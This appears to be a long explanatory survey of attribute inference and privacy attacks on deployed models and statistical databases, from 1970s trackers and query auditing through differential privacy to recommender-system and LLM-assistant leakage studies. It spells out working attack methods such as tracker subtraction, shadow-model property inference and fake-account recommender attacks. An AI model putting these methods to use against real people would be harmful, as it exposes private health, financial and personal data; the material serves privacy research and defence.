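# Inferring sensitive attributes from the answers of deployed models

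## What a model's answers can reveal, and about whom

A deployed machine-learning model takes queries, such as a patient's record, a photograph or a typed question, and returns answers. An answer may be a single label such as "high risk", a number, a passage of text, or a confidence vector, which lists the probability the model assigns to each possible label. Attribute inference means using these answers to work out a sensitive fact about a person, such as a diagnosis or a religion, that nobody meant to disclose. Ordinary queries are enough to do this without breaking into the system, as long as the answers vary with the hidden fact.

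The EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides a working list of sensitive data. *Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list covers health, genetic and biometric data, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, trade-union membership, and political, religious or philosophical views. It omits debts, though many people keep them just as private and some experiments on inference include them.

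### The parties

Suppose a hospital has trained a model on 50,000 past admissions. A doctor enters a patient's age, sex, postcode, medicines and diabetes status, and the model returns the probability of an emergency readmission within thirty days. One former patient, Maria, has told neither her employer nor her insurer whether she has diabetes.

Maria is the data subject, the person whom the data concern. The doctor is the end user. The provider is the hospital, or the cloud company that runs the model on its behalf, and it sees every query and answer. An outside attacker is anyone else who obtains answers and tries to learn more from them than the service is meant to reveal. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a patient who types her own details into a health app is both end user and data subject. A provider can also draw inferences about its own customers. Someone can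 learn sensitive information without misusing the model. Jegorova and colleagues distinguish the "honest-but-curious" user, who uses a model as its designers intended and notices what leaks, from the adversary who sets out to extract data.

The harm depends on who learns the fact. An insurer that finds out about Maria's diabetes could raise her premium or refuse to cover her, where the law allows it. An employer could pass her over for a job. Even if she loses no money, colleagues may learn of a condition she had chosen to keep private, and she cannot undo that. A wrong guess can also do harm, since an insurer that mistakenly infers diabetes may refuse a healthy applicant, who is unlikely to find out why.

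### Whose data an answer can expose

Some leaks are about the training records. If Maria's admission is among the 50,000, the model may fit her record more closely than one it wasn't trained on, and its answers can reveal this.

Other leaks concern the query subject, the person whose data somebody submits, who may never have visited the hospital. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *DIKAIOS*, describe how this works when the attacker sees only the model's output. The attacker collects records of other people whose sensitive attribute is known and runs them through the model. The attacker then trains a second model to predict the attribute from the first model's answers, and uses it to guess the target's attribute from the target's answer. The provider cannot prevent this just by deleting the attribute from the inputs. A readmission model without a diabetes field still receives a list of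 medicines, so its risk scores will tend to differ between diabetics and everyone else.

A third source is data that the system holds while it answers. Assistants built on large language models keep notes on their users and read their mail and calendars. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. Its message to the travel coordinator, a work contact, asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The coordinator can guess that the user has diabetes, although the message never mentions it. Huang and colleagues tested five models on routine tasks like this, with a separate language model playing the recipient. Under instructions to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the sensitive attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. The simulated recipient still had it among its top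 three guesses in 16% to 25% of cases, after a correction for how often it made the same guess when the assistant held no sensitive data. That recipient was a capable language model looking for secrets, so a busy hotel clerk would probably notice less.

The cues may be ones a human reader could not spot. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that private data in a model's context can change the wording, length and format of its replies to unrelated requests, and that a decoder built for that particular model can infer information about the data from these changes.

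Research has covered these sources unevenly. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) sorts privacy incidents with language models into five kinds and finds that 92% of papers deal with only two, the memorisation of training data and the direct leakage of chats (for instance, through a breach at the provider). The remaining 8% cover the inference of attributes, leaks from an agent's context and the gathering of scattered online facts.

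### The attacks by name

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a person's record works out a sensitive value missing from it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) limits the term to training records in its glossary entry *attribute inference attacks*. Aalmoes and colleagues also apply it to people described in queries. The wider usage suits Maria's situation better, since her insurer would act on the diagnosis whether or not her record had been in the training data.

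The two usages reflect a disagreement about what counts as a privacy risk. A model that has learned which medicines go with diabetes will help an attacker guess the diagnosis of people whose data it was never trained on. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) leaves open whether this is a privacy risk of the model. A provider might reasonably reply that the link between medicines and disease is medical knowledge. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) argues that this reply works only if the attacker already had that knowledge. If the model supplies it and so improves the guess about an individual, the paper counts that as a privacy risk.

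Membership inference starts from a complete record and determines whether that record was in the training data. This can reveal a sensitive attribute if people were included because they had it. If the hospital had trained a separate model on diabetic patients only, proof that Maria's record was in the training data would reveal that she has diabetes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025) gives the similar example of a study of a rare disease, and *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) gives a financial example, a model trained on records of loan defaults.

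Property inference reveals a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of women in it. It usually exposes the owner of the data rather than any one patient. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, considered two hospitals that pool their records to predict how long patients will stay. One hospital wants to know whether the other treats more women than men. It trains about a hundred imitation models, known as shadow models, half on data with mostly female patients and half on data without a female majority. It sends them all the same few hundred queries and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their confidence vectors. Then it sends the same queries to the real model and applies the classifier to the results. The attack worked even though sex had almost no correlation with length of stay.

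In model inversion, the attacker works backwards from a label, adjusting a made-up input until the model's confidence in that label is as high as it will go. For the readmission model, the result would be a typical high-risk patient, not Maria. For a face-recognition model, where each label is one person, the result can resemble that person's face. Some older papers use "model inversion" to mean attribute inference. Salem and colleagues trace the confusion to the first formal definition of attribute inference, which appeared under the name "model inversion".

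Data extraction recovers training examples themselves, word for word, and mostly concerns models that generate text or images. If the hospital had trained a chatbot on old discharge letters, using a prompt to make it reproduce Maria's letter would be data extraction.

### What the attacker can see, and already knows

Black-box access means that the attacker can send queries and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. How much the attacker can learn depends on what the answers contain. NIST's definition allows for either labels or confidence scores, and Salem and colleagues note that some services, including certain spam filters, return only the top label. A provider can also cap the number of queries. With a chatbot, the attacker may see only text. Fairoze and colleagues worked under that restriction, without the word-by-word probabilities that some services supply.

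White-box access includes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A company that ships a model inside a phone app gives white-box access to anyone who can take the app apart. An attacker with black-box access can sometimes gain white-box access by sending enough queries to build a working copy of the model. Many cases fall between the two and are called gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Definitions vary somewhat, and NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, which would make most of the attacks above pointless.

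An attacker's background knowledge matters as much as access to the model. An attacker who wants Maria's diagnosis usually needs the rest of her record, and may find her age and postcode on social media and hear from a colleague that she was readmitted to hospital. A simple attack is then to submit her record twice, once with diabetes marked "yes" and once with "no", and see which version gets a higher confidence score for readmission, the outcome that actually happened. Many attacks also require records of other people who resemble the training population. Jayaraman and Evans varied the number of these records from 50 to 50,000. An attacker with close to 50,000 may be able to guess the diagnosis from population statistics alone, a method called imputation, and gain little from the model.

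### Measuring success

Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, is the most common measure and often the least informative. Suppose 1,000 patients are on an attacker's list and 100 of them have diabetes. An attacker who guesses "no diabetes" for every patient, without using the model, is right 90% of the time but learns nothing about any of them. Jayaraman and Evans found that a published attribute inference attack did worse than this kind of guessing. It inferred race correctly for 65% of people in US census records, while always guessing the most common race was right for 78%.

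Three other measures are more informative. Positive predictive value is the share of the attacker's positive guesses that are right. The true positive rate is the share of actual diabetics whom the attacker identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-diabetics whom the attacker wrongly identifies as diabetic. The table shows all of them for three invented attackers.

| Attacker | Patients named as diabetic | Correctly named | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | True positive rate | False positive rate |
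|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "no" for everyone | 0 | 0 | 90% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Names many | 200 | 80 | 86% | 40% | 80% | 13.3% |
| Names few | 10 | 9 | 90.8% | 90% | 9% | 0.11% |

By accuracy, the attacker who names many patients does worse than one who makes no effort, and the attacker who names few is barely ahead. Yet that last attacker holds a list of ten people, nine of whom really are diabetic. Salem and colleagues recommend correcting accuracy for the baseline, with a quantity called advantage:

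advantage = (success rate − baseline rate) / (1 − baseline rate)

For the short list, this gives (0.908 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.08, where 1 is a perfect attack. The correction removes the false impression of 90% success, but an average over 1,000 people still does not show the nine people.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) make the same objection with two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. The researchers also found this problem in practice when they ran a simple membership attack on an image classifier. The attack counts a picture as a training example when the model's error on it is small. It was 60% accurate overall, against a baseline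 of 50%, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of pictures it was surest were training examples.

They propose fixing a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true positive rate there. The simple attack scored zero on that test. Later papers still use this measure. *ImpMIA* (2025) adopts it, arguing that false alarms make an attack unreliable while misses do the attacker little harm, and *LeakBoost* (2026) treats it as the convention in the field.

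A low false positive rate can make an attack look more accurate than it is when the condition is rare. If the attacker who names few patients has the same true and false positive rates in a population of 10,000 in which 100 people have the disease, the attacker still finds nine of them but now also names eleven healthy people. The positive predictive value drops from 90% to 45%. Jayaraman and Evans therefore score attacks by positive predictive value and aim them at minority values, arguing that people with an uncommon value usually have the most to lose. Their targets were Hispanic ethnicity in Texas hospital records, at about 28% of patients, and Asian race in the census data, at about 6%. Picking people at random would be right about 28% and 6% of the time, so an attack has to be judged against those figures.

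## Statistical databases: refusing queries and adding noise, 1977 to 2006

Decades before anyone deployed a machine-learning model, statisticians were studying what answers reveal. A statistical database answers only questions about counts, totals and averages, so that a census office or hospital can share these figures without showing outsiders anyone's record. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Inference Control* dates the practice of disguising individual firms' figures in economic statistics to the 1920s, and its systematic study to work on census data. Until the 1960s the US census released one record in a thousand on tape, without names or exact addresses and with some noise in the figures. It also withheld extreme values, because one rich family could raise a small village's average income enough for a reader to work out what the family earned.

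In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a demanding goal for such databases. According to *Practicing Differential Privacy in Health Care* (Dankar and El Emam, 2013), the goal was that no one should be able to learn anything about a person from the database that they could not learn without it. For Maria, the former patient with undisclosed diabetes, this would mean that an insurer with full use of the hospital's statistics could learn nothing about her that it could not have learned without them, whatever it already knew.

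### One salary from two totals

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how easily exact totals can reveal facts about one person. Its example is a database of the twelve employees of an invented university college. The database lists each person's sex, department, position, salary and political contributions, and a program returns the count or the total for any group a user describes. Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors. Anyone who knows this can ask for the total salary of female computer science professors and get Dodd's salary, $15,000.

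The obvious remedy is a minimum query size, so that the program refuses to answer when fewer than k people match the description. The program also needs a maximum. Otherwise a user could subtract the total salary of everyone except female computer science professors ($179,000) from the total for all twelve employees ($194,000) and learn that the only female computer science professor earns $15,000. With k set at 2, the program therefore answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people.

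Dodd's salary can still be worked out. The college's five women together earn $90,000, and the four who are not computer science professors together earn $75,000. Both groups are within the limits, but subtracting the second total from the first gives Dodd's salary, $15,000. Averages can reveal a salary in the same way. Anderson recalls that his laboratory once had only one female full professor. Anyone who knew the number of professors could have calculated her salary from the average for all professors and the average for the men.

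Denning and colleagues call a description such as "women who are not computer science professors" an individual tracker, an idea from earlier work by Jan Schlörer. The attacker splits what they know about the target into two parts, here "female" and "computer science professor". The attacker then asks about everyone who fits the first part, asks about everyone who fits the first part but not the second, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If either group is too small, the attacker can add the same unrelated people to both, and they cancel out in the subtraction.

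An individual tracker works for one target only. A general tracker works for everyone in the database. It is any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members, where n is the number of people in the database. To find the total for a small group C that the program refuses to discuss, the attacker calculates

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

In the college, T can be the seven men. Dodd and the men together earn $119,000. Dodd and everyone who is not a man are just the five women, since Dodd is one of them, and they earn $90,000. The sum of these two figures counts Dodd twice and every other employee once, so subtracting the overall total of $194,000 leaves Dodd's $15,000. The attacker can use the same T to find any other employee's earnings.

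A stricter limit delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. Denning and colleagues prove that a general tracker exists whenever k is at most a quarter of n and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. When k is between a quarter and a third of n, a pair of groups can serve the same purpose. With k at 4, the college's program would answer only questions about groups of 4 to 8 people, but an attacker could still work out from four permitted totals that Dodd gave $50 to political causes. When k is more than a third of n, individual trackers usually still exist, and the program refuses so many questions that researchers have little use for it.

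Trackers are also easy to find. Schlörer examined 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database and found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of them. An attacker who knows ten facts about a patient can find an individual tracker, if one exists, within 1,024 queries, because there are at most that many ways to split the facts. Guessing may be enough to find a general tracker. If every value in a category is equally common, more than 99% of the possible groups will often work. Real categories are rarely so even, and Denning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases, but their conclusion does not depend on the exact percentage. They conclude that a database cannot both give exact statistics for every group a user might describe and keep every individual's record secret.

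### Checking each query against the earlier ones

A database that refuses some queries needs a better rule for choosing which to refuse. Subtracting one answer from another reveals a person's data only when the two groups are nearly the same, so the database could refuse any query that shares too many people with an earlier one. According to InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*, a textbook extract, two users can get around this rule by dividing the queries between them and pooling the answers. The rule also prevents the database from releasing figures both for all patients and for those who had a particular treatment, a comparison medical researchers often need. Anderson adds that one person may register under two names, and that an attacker may take over an honest user's account.

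An office that publishes fixed tables does not have to keep track of users, but it has to hide more than the sensitive figures. Anderson gives the example of a university that publishes average marks for each combination of major and minor subject. Only two students combine geology with chemistry, so either could work out the other's mark from their average. The university has to leave out that average and three others, because readers could otherwise recover it from the averages for the whole row or column. In a table with m attributes, hiding one cell generally means hiding 2^m − 1 others.

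In query auditing, software called an auditor keeps a list of the queries already answered and works out whether a new answer, combined with the old ones, would reveal anyone's value. Shmatikov distinguishes two uses in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides. An offline auditor examines a finished list of queries and answers. It can detect that a hospital's published figures gave away Maria's diagnosis, but the hospital cannot take the figures back. An online auditor examines each query as it arrives and refuses those that would complete a disclosure.

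The check is routine for salary totals if the auditor treats a salary as a number that could take any value. Each answered query is a linear equation, and the auditor tests whether adding and subtracting the equations can isolate one person's salary. A computer does this quickly even for thousands of people.

Yes-or-no facts such as a diagnosis are harder. Shmatikov gives an example with four unknown values, which could stand for four patients, with 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. A user has received three counts:

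x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

Each patient either has diabetes or does not, so each value must be 0 or 1. The last two equations show that x and y are equal. They cannot both be 1, because the first count would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, z and w are 1, and three ordinary counts have disclosed four diagnoses. An auditor that used only the linear algebra would have allowed these counts, because if the values could be any numbers, the equations would have infinitely many solutions, such as 0.3 for x and y, 0.7 for z and 0.4 for w.

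Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan showed in 2003 that the correct check for such data is coNP-complete. This means that no known method is sure to finish in a manageable time as the number of patients grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Trying every combination of diagnoses is impractical, since 50 patients already allow more than a million billion. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) extended the analysis to other kinds of statistical query. They identified all the classes that an auditor can check efficiently and showed that the rest are coNP-complete, assuming a conjecture they considered plausible.

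These results are about the hardest cases, and an auditor can use a test that takes less computation if it is allowed to refuse some safe queries. Shmatikov describes one that Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proposed. Suppose Maria has diabetes, another patient does not, and every query so far has included either both of them or neither. Swapping their diagnoses would leave all the answers unchanged, so the answers cannot show which of the two is diabetic. If every patient has such a partner, the answers do not reveal anyone's diagnosis.

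To find the partners, the auditor has to look at the true diagnoses. Any count might equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it has diabetes. An auditor that ruled this out for every possible database, without looking at the real one, would have to refuse the first question. But if the auditor looks at the real data, its refusals depend on the diagnoses it is supposed to protect.

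### Refusals that reveal the secret

Suppose a database holds the debts of five people, in thousands of dollars, and the auditor refuses any query whose answer would reveal one person's exact debt. A user asks for the largest of the five debts and receives the answer 10. The user then asks for the largest debt among the first four people. If one of those four owes 10, the answer is 10 again. This does not show who owes it, so the auditor answers. If the largest debt among the four is lower, the answer would show that the fifth person owes 10, so the auditor refuses. A user who knows the rule can therefore infer the fifth person's debt from the refusal.

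Shmatikov gives two further examples, both due to Kobbi Nissim. In one, the sum of three values is 15, and the auditor refuses to give their maximum. The maximum would reveal an individual value only if all three were equal, so the refusal shows that each is 5.

In the other example, all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor tries to stop users from learning any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values, from which the user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third values and gets 50. The second value therefore cannot be near 100, so the user learns that the first two people's values are near 0 and the third person's is near 50.

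Designers of earlier auditors had overlooked the problem. Kenthapadi's 2006 Stanford doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that an attacker could use some of these auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a remedy in which the auditor must decide whether to answer without consulting the secret data. It may use only the earlier queries, its answers to them and the new query, all of which the user also has. It considers every database that fits the answers so far, and refuses if a truthful answer would expose someone in any of them. The user could run the same calculation and predict each refusal, and so learns nothing new from it. In the example of the five debts, the auditor refuses the second question whatever the first four people owe.

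This rule causes many needless refusals. If each of the five people is equally likely to have the largest debt, four out of five refusals of that second question protect nobody. InformIT gives a similar example with a sum and a maximum, in which a simulatable auditor refuses to give the maximum whether or not the three values are equal. For exact counts of yes-or-no facts, the rule forbids even the first query.

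Even so, the rule protects only against the disclosure of exact values. It would let an attacker learn that a debt is between $9,990 and $10,000, although the remaining uncertainty gives the debtor no useful privacy. Kenthapadi therefore added a probabilistic definition that also covers partial disclosure.

Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, later proposed an auditor that still refuses queries but works out everything a user can deduce from each refusal and adds it to the record it uses to check the next query. Their method handles a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations, but it has to solve a series of optimisation problems.

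A query auditor cannot check answers that users got from another source. Anderson describes a British system of the 1990s that sold drug companies figures on prescribing, with the names of patients and doctors removed. He had evaluated its first version and found that an alert sales representative could still recognise a doctor whose prescriptions dropped in the week she went skiing. The operator fixed this by switching to percentages, leaving out some doctors at random and shifting the dates. By 2015 a competitor was selling similar figures disguised in a different way, and a drug company with access to both could occasionally work out what an individual doctor prescribed.

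### How much noise a database needs

A database can also answer every query but make the answers inexact. Several methods of doing this were in use by the 1980s. Dalenius and Steven Reiss proposed data swapping in 1978, according to *Data Swapping*. A census office that uses it exchanges some values between records, so a family with two teenagers may be listed in the next county. Other systems compute each answer from a random sample of the matching records, or add a random amount to the result.

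Anderson calls the methods of this period "rather ad hoc". Designers had no theory for choosing how much noise would protect individuals without ruining the statistics.

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim asked how large the errors in a database's answers must be to stop an attacker from reconstructing nearly the whole database. In their model, the database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. An attacker can choose any subset of the people and ask how many have a 1, and the system returns the count with some error.

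An attacker with unlimited time can ask how many people are diabetic in every possible subset of a 10,000-person database. If no answer is off by more than 250, the attacker can search all possible databases for one whose counts are all within 250 of the answers. For the group of people this candidate wrongly lists as diabetic, the true count is zero and the candidate's count is the size of the group. The system's answer is within 250 of both, so the group has at most 500 members. By the same argument, the candidate wrongly lists at most 500 people as healthy, so it is right about at least 9,000 of the 10,000.

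No attacker could ask that many questions, but a realistic number is enough if the noise is smaller. Dinur and Nissim showed that an attacker can query random subsets and use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find a database that fits the answers. Smith and Ullman (2021), in *Lower Bounds for Query Release*, restate the thresholds in modern form:

| Queries answered | Largest error in a count that still lets the attacker recover 90% of the bits | For n = 10,000 |
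|---|---|---|
| 20n | a fixed fraction of √n | 200,000 queries, error of some fraction of 100 |
| 2^n (every subset) | n/40 | error of 250 |

If one person in ten has diabetes, recovering 90% of the values correctly is no better than guessing "no" for everyone, but the attack becomes much more accurate when the errors in the answers are smaller. When the attacker queries every subset, the number of people listed wrongly is at most four times the largest error in any answer. If every answer is accurate to within 25, the attacker therefore makes at most 100 mistakes among 10,000 people.

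The result holds for any way of generating the noise, as long as the errors stay within the threshold. But the attacker must be able to pick arbitrary subsets, which a system that accepts only questions about age and sex would not allow. Schlörer's medical records suggest that a system that accepts more characteristics comes much closer to allowing this, because if ten characteristics single out almost every patient, an attacker can use them to select almost any subset of patients.

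An error of around √n matters more for small counts than for large ones. In a database of 10,000 people, where √n is 100, a count of 1,000 diabetics that may be off by 100 is still useful to a health planner, but a count for a ward of 40 patients is not. A database owner who limits the number of queries needs much less noise. InformIT gives the example of a limit of about √n queries, which would be 100 here, and suggests that this may be reasonable for a large database.

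### Differential privacy

Dinur and Nissim had shown which levels of noise were too low, but not which were safe. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a definition that answers this, differential privacy. It compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised procedure K, which produces the answers, is ε-differentially private if for every such pair, and for every set S of possible outputs,

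Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. With ε at 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. Suppose an insurer knows every record in the hospital's database except for Maria's diagnosis, and puts the chance that she has diabetes at 10%. After one answer with ε at 0.5, the insurer's estimate can rise no higher than 15.5% and fall no lower than 6.3%, whatever else the insurer knows.

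The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the query, which is the most that one person's record can change the true answer. A count has a sensitivity of 1, because one patient adds either one or nothing. The Laplace mechanism, which Dankar and El Emam describe as the most commonly used method, adds a random number y from the Laplace distribution. This distribution is symmetric around zero and has the density

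p(y) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|y| / b), where b = sensitivity / ε

The scale of the noise is b. If the true count changes by 1, the probability density at any output changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b). For a count, b = 1/ε, so this factor equals the permitted e^ε.

Suppose 5,000 of a hospital's 50,000 patients have diabetes, and a researcher asks for the number with ε set to 0.5. The noise has a scale of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2 times that, or about 2.8. The published figure will be within 6 of the truth 95% of the time, an error too small to matter for health planning. An attacker who knows every other patient's diagnosis has to work out whether the true count is 4,999 or 5,000. Starting from even odds, the attacker can be right at most 62% of the time. The tracker works no better, because the difference between two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 4, and the attacker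 is trying to detect a difference of 1.

The attacker can repeat the query. If the system adds fresh noise each time, the errors tend to cancel, and the average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.28. An attacker who uses that average to choose between 4,999 and 5,000 will be right about 96% of the time. Differential privacy does not prevent this, but it provides a way to measure the privacy loss. Dwork proved that the epsilons of successive answers add up, a property called composition, so 100 answers at 0.5 each have a total epsilon of 50.

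| Answers averaged | Standard deviation | Total epsilon | Largest change in the probability of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2 | 7.4 times |
| 25 | 0.57 | 12.5 | about 270,000 times |
| 100 | 0.28 | 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ times |

Returning the same noisy answer to a repeated question does not stop users from averaging out the noise. A user can calculate the total number of diabetics by adding the counts for men and women, do the same by age group or postcode, and average the totals. The database's owner therefore has to limit the total epsilon. Dankar and El Emam describe this limit as a budget that all users share, because they might collude. Each answer uses up part of the budget, and the database has to shut down when it runs out, so a system built to answer with noise also ends up refusing queries. If the epsilon for each query is fixed in advance,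 these refusals depend only on how much of the budget earlier queries have used, so they reveal nothing about the data.

Under this basic rule, a fixed privacy budget is divided among the queries, so the noise in each answer grows in proportion to the number of queries. If the hospital wants to answer 100 counts with a total epsilon of 0.5, each gets 0.005, and the standard deviation of the noise rises from 2.8 to about 283. That much noise is tolerable in a count of 5,000 but would make the count for a single ward useless. A relaxed definition allows the guarantee to fail by a small additional probability, δ. Smith and Ullman show that under this definition the noise need grow only with the square root of the number of queries. They also show that differential privacy with small enough parameters prevents the reconstruction of a database of random bits. However, a differentially private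 system that answers enough arbitrary queries must still make errors at least as large as Dinur and Nissim's thresholds.

Noise distorts answers most when the database is small or the data are uneven. If the owner caps salaries at $25,000, the most anyone in Dodd's college earns, one person can change a salary total by up to $25,000, and with ε at 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of about $71,000. That noise would protect Dodd's $15,000 but make the women's total of $90,000 useless. Dankar and El Emam explain that the mechanism sets the noise by the most extreme value that could occur, even if it isn't in the database, because it must also protect anyone who might have that value.

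Dankar and El Emam's main criticism concerns epsilon. They found no experimental work that would help a hospital choose a value, and the papers they reviewed used values from 0.01 to 10. One record can change the probability of a result by 1% at 0.01 and by a factor of 22,000 at 10, so readers learn little from the label "differentially private" unless they also know epsilon. Dwork regarded the choice as a social question that her work could not settle. Dankar and El Emam add that the risk of identifying someone at a given epsilon varies with the data, which makes it hard for a hospital to tell patients what the guarantee means for them.

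### Why Dalenius's goal is out of reach

Differential privacy guarantees less than Dalenius wanted, and Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can meet his standard. Her best-known illustration, which Dankar and El Emam quote, uses the height of the American radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose Gross's exact height is secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little on its own, but combined with the published average it gives her exact height. By Dalenius's standard, the database has breached her privacy, even if it never contained her record.

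The proof generalizes this story. A useful database gives its users information that they could not have predicted. Suppose the attacker already holds a secret about some person, encrypted with that information as the key. The attacker cannot read the secret without the database, which supplies the key. A database can avoid this only by giving its users no new information. Adding noise does not help, because any useful information that survives the noise can still serve as the key.

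Ordinary research can produce the same effect without encryption, although the construction itself might seem contrived because somebody must already know the secret to encrypt it. Suppose a man's insurer knows that he smokes but not how dangerous smoking is. A study of other people then finds that smoking causes lung cancer. The insurer now knows that the man's risk is higher than it had thought, and it raises his premium. It has learned something sensitive about him from a database that never included him, and only suppressing the finding would have prevented this.

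Dwork's definition instead concerns the difference that being in the database makes to a person. If the smoker's study had been differentially private with a small epsilon, each possible result would have been almost as likely without his data, and his chance of paying a higher premium would have been almost the same. The higher premium is therefore not a breach under differential privacy. Differential privacy also would not stop the hospital's readmission model from learning which medicines are associated with diabetes, or an insurer from applying that knowledge to Maria.

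## The first attribute inference attacks on predictive models, 2011 to 2016

A statistical database releases totals and averages, while a predictive system releases guesses, such as what a customer may want to buy or how much of a drug a patient needs. The first researchers to test on a large scale whether such guesses could expose a person's record studied the recommender systems of shopping and hobby websites.

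### Purchases inferred from "related items" lists

Amazon shows a list headed "Customers who bought this item also bought" next to many of its products. Software compiles these lists from the purchases of all customers, a method called collaborative filtering. Anyone can read the lists, which don't name any customers. In 2011 Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues showed in *You Might Also Like* that changes in such lists from one day to the next can still reveal what an individual bought.

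The attacker must already know some of the target's purchases, perhaps from public reviews. Suppose Maria has reviewed five obscure books on unrelated subjects and now buys a guide to living with diabetes. For each of the five books, the shop's software counts one more customer who also owns the guide. Few people buy these books, so one extra customer can move the guide up their lists. An attacker who checks the lists every day sees the guide appear or rise in all five at about the same time. Hardly anyone else owns all five books, so the attacker concludes that Maria bought the guide. The trackers of the 1970s used a similar subtraction, but compared two overlapping groups instead of two dates.

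Bestsellers are of little use for this attack, because their lists change with general trends. An attacker learns little more from two seasons of a television series than from one, since mostly the same people watch both. The researchers therefore gave more weight to obscure items and to items from different genres. They tested the attack on four websites and on a recommender system they built from Netflix viewers' film ratings.

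| System | People tested | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch (personal questions) | 5 volunteers | 15 answers each | A third of the hidden answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing (books) | 3 very active users | 200 books each | 6 inferences per user at 90% accuracy, or 58 at 50% |
| Last.fm (music) | 9 users | 500 most-played tracks each | For one user, 7 correct at 70% accuracy, or 557 at 21% |
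| Amazon | 999 reviewers | Everything they had reviewed | Three cases confirmed, accuracy unknown |
| Simulation with Netflix data | About 1,570 active users | Half of each user's ratings | 4.5% of the month's transactions, at 90% accuracy |

Most of these samples are small. The five Hunch volunteers had 25 hidden answers between them, so a third of them is about eight. Last.fm was a hard case because it updated its lists only once during the experiment, after four months, and one listener's effect was mixed with the effects of millions of others.

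The researchers had no Amazon purchase records to check their inferences against. Their program made 290,182 inferences in a month, and they could confirm an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item. In one case, a gay-themed film entered the related-items lists of five products a man had reviewed, and its sales rank jumped from just under 50,000 to under 20,000. The program inferred that he had bought it, and he reviewed it within a month. Someone who reviews a purchase is not hiding it, so such cases show that the attack can work but not how often it is right about purchases people keep private.

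An attack with low accuracy can still do harm. Calandrino and colleagues point out that a victim can deny an uncertain inference, but that a denial is little help against an insurer who sets prices by risk.

They also describe a more direct attack that uses fake accounts. Some recommender systems find the k customers most similar to a user and recommend what those customers bought. The attacker opens k accounts and gives each the same history of about eight items the target is known to have. The nearest neighbours of each fake account are then the other fake accounts and the target. Any recommended item outside the fake history almost certainly comes from the target's record.

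To test whether the attack did more than predict people's tastes, the researchers compared it with a standard statistical predictor on simulated Hunch users. The attack got 74% of the hidden answers right, while the predictor, working from the same published figures, got 34%. In the Netflix simulation, a typical film that the attack correctly inferred was not among the top 1,000 that a predictor would have suggested for that viewer. The attack works best on people with unusual tastes, and it fails on anyone who is not in the database, even if many similar customers are.

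### A genotype inferred from a drug dose

The next target was a formula for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little warfarin leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks of blood tests until it is stable. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect how much a patient needs, and by 2013 researchers had written more than fifty papers on formulas that predict the stable dose from these genes and other facts about the patient.

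Researchers usually keep the patients' records private but publish the formulas in journals. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether a formula alone could help an attacker work out a patient's genes. They called their method model inversion, though it is attribute inference in the sense used here.

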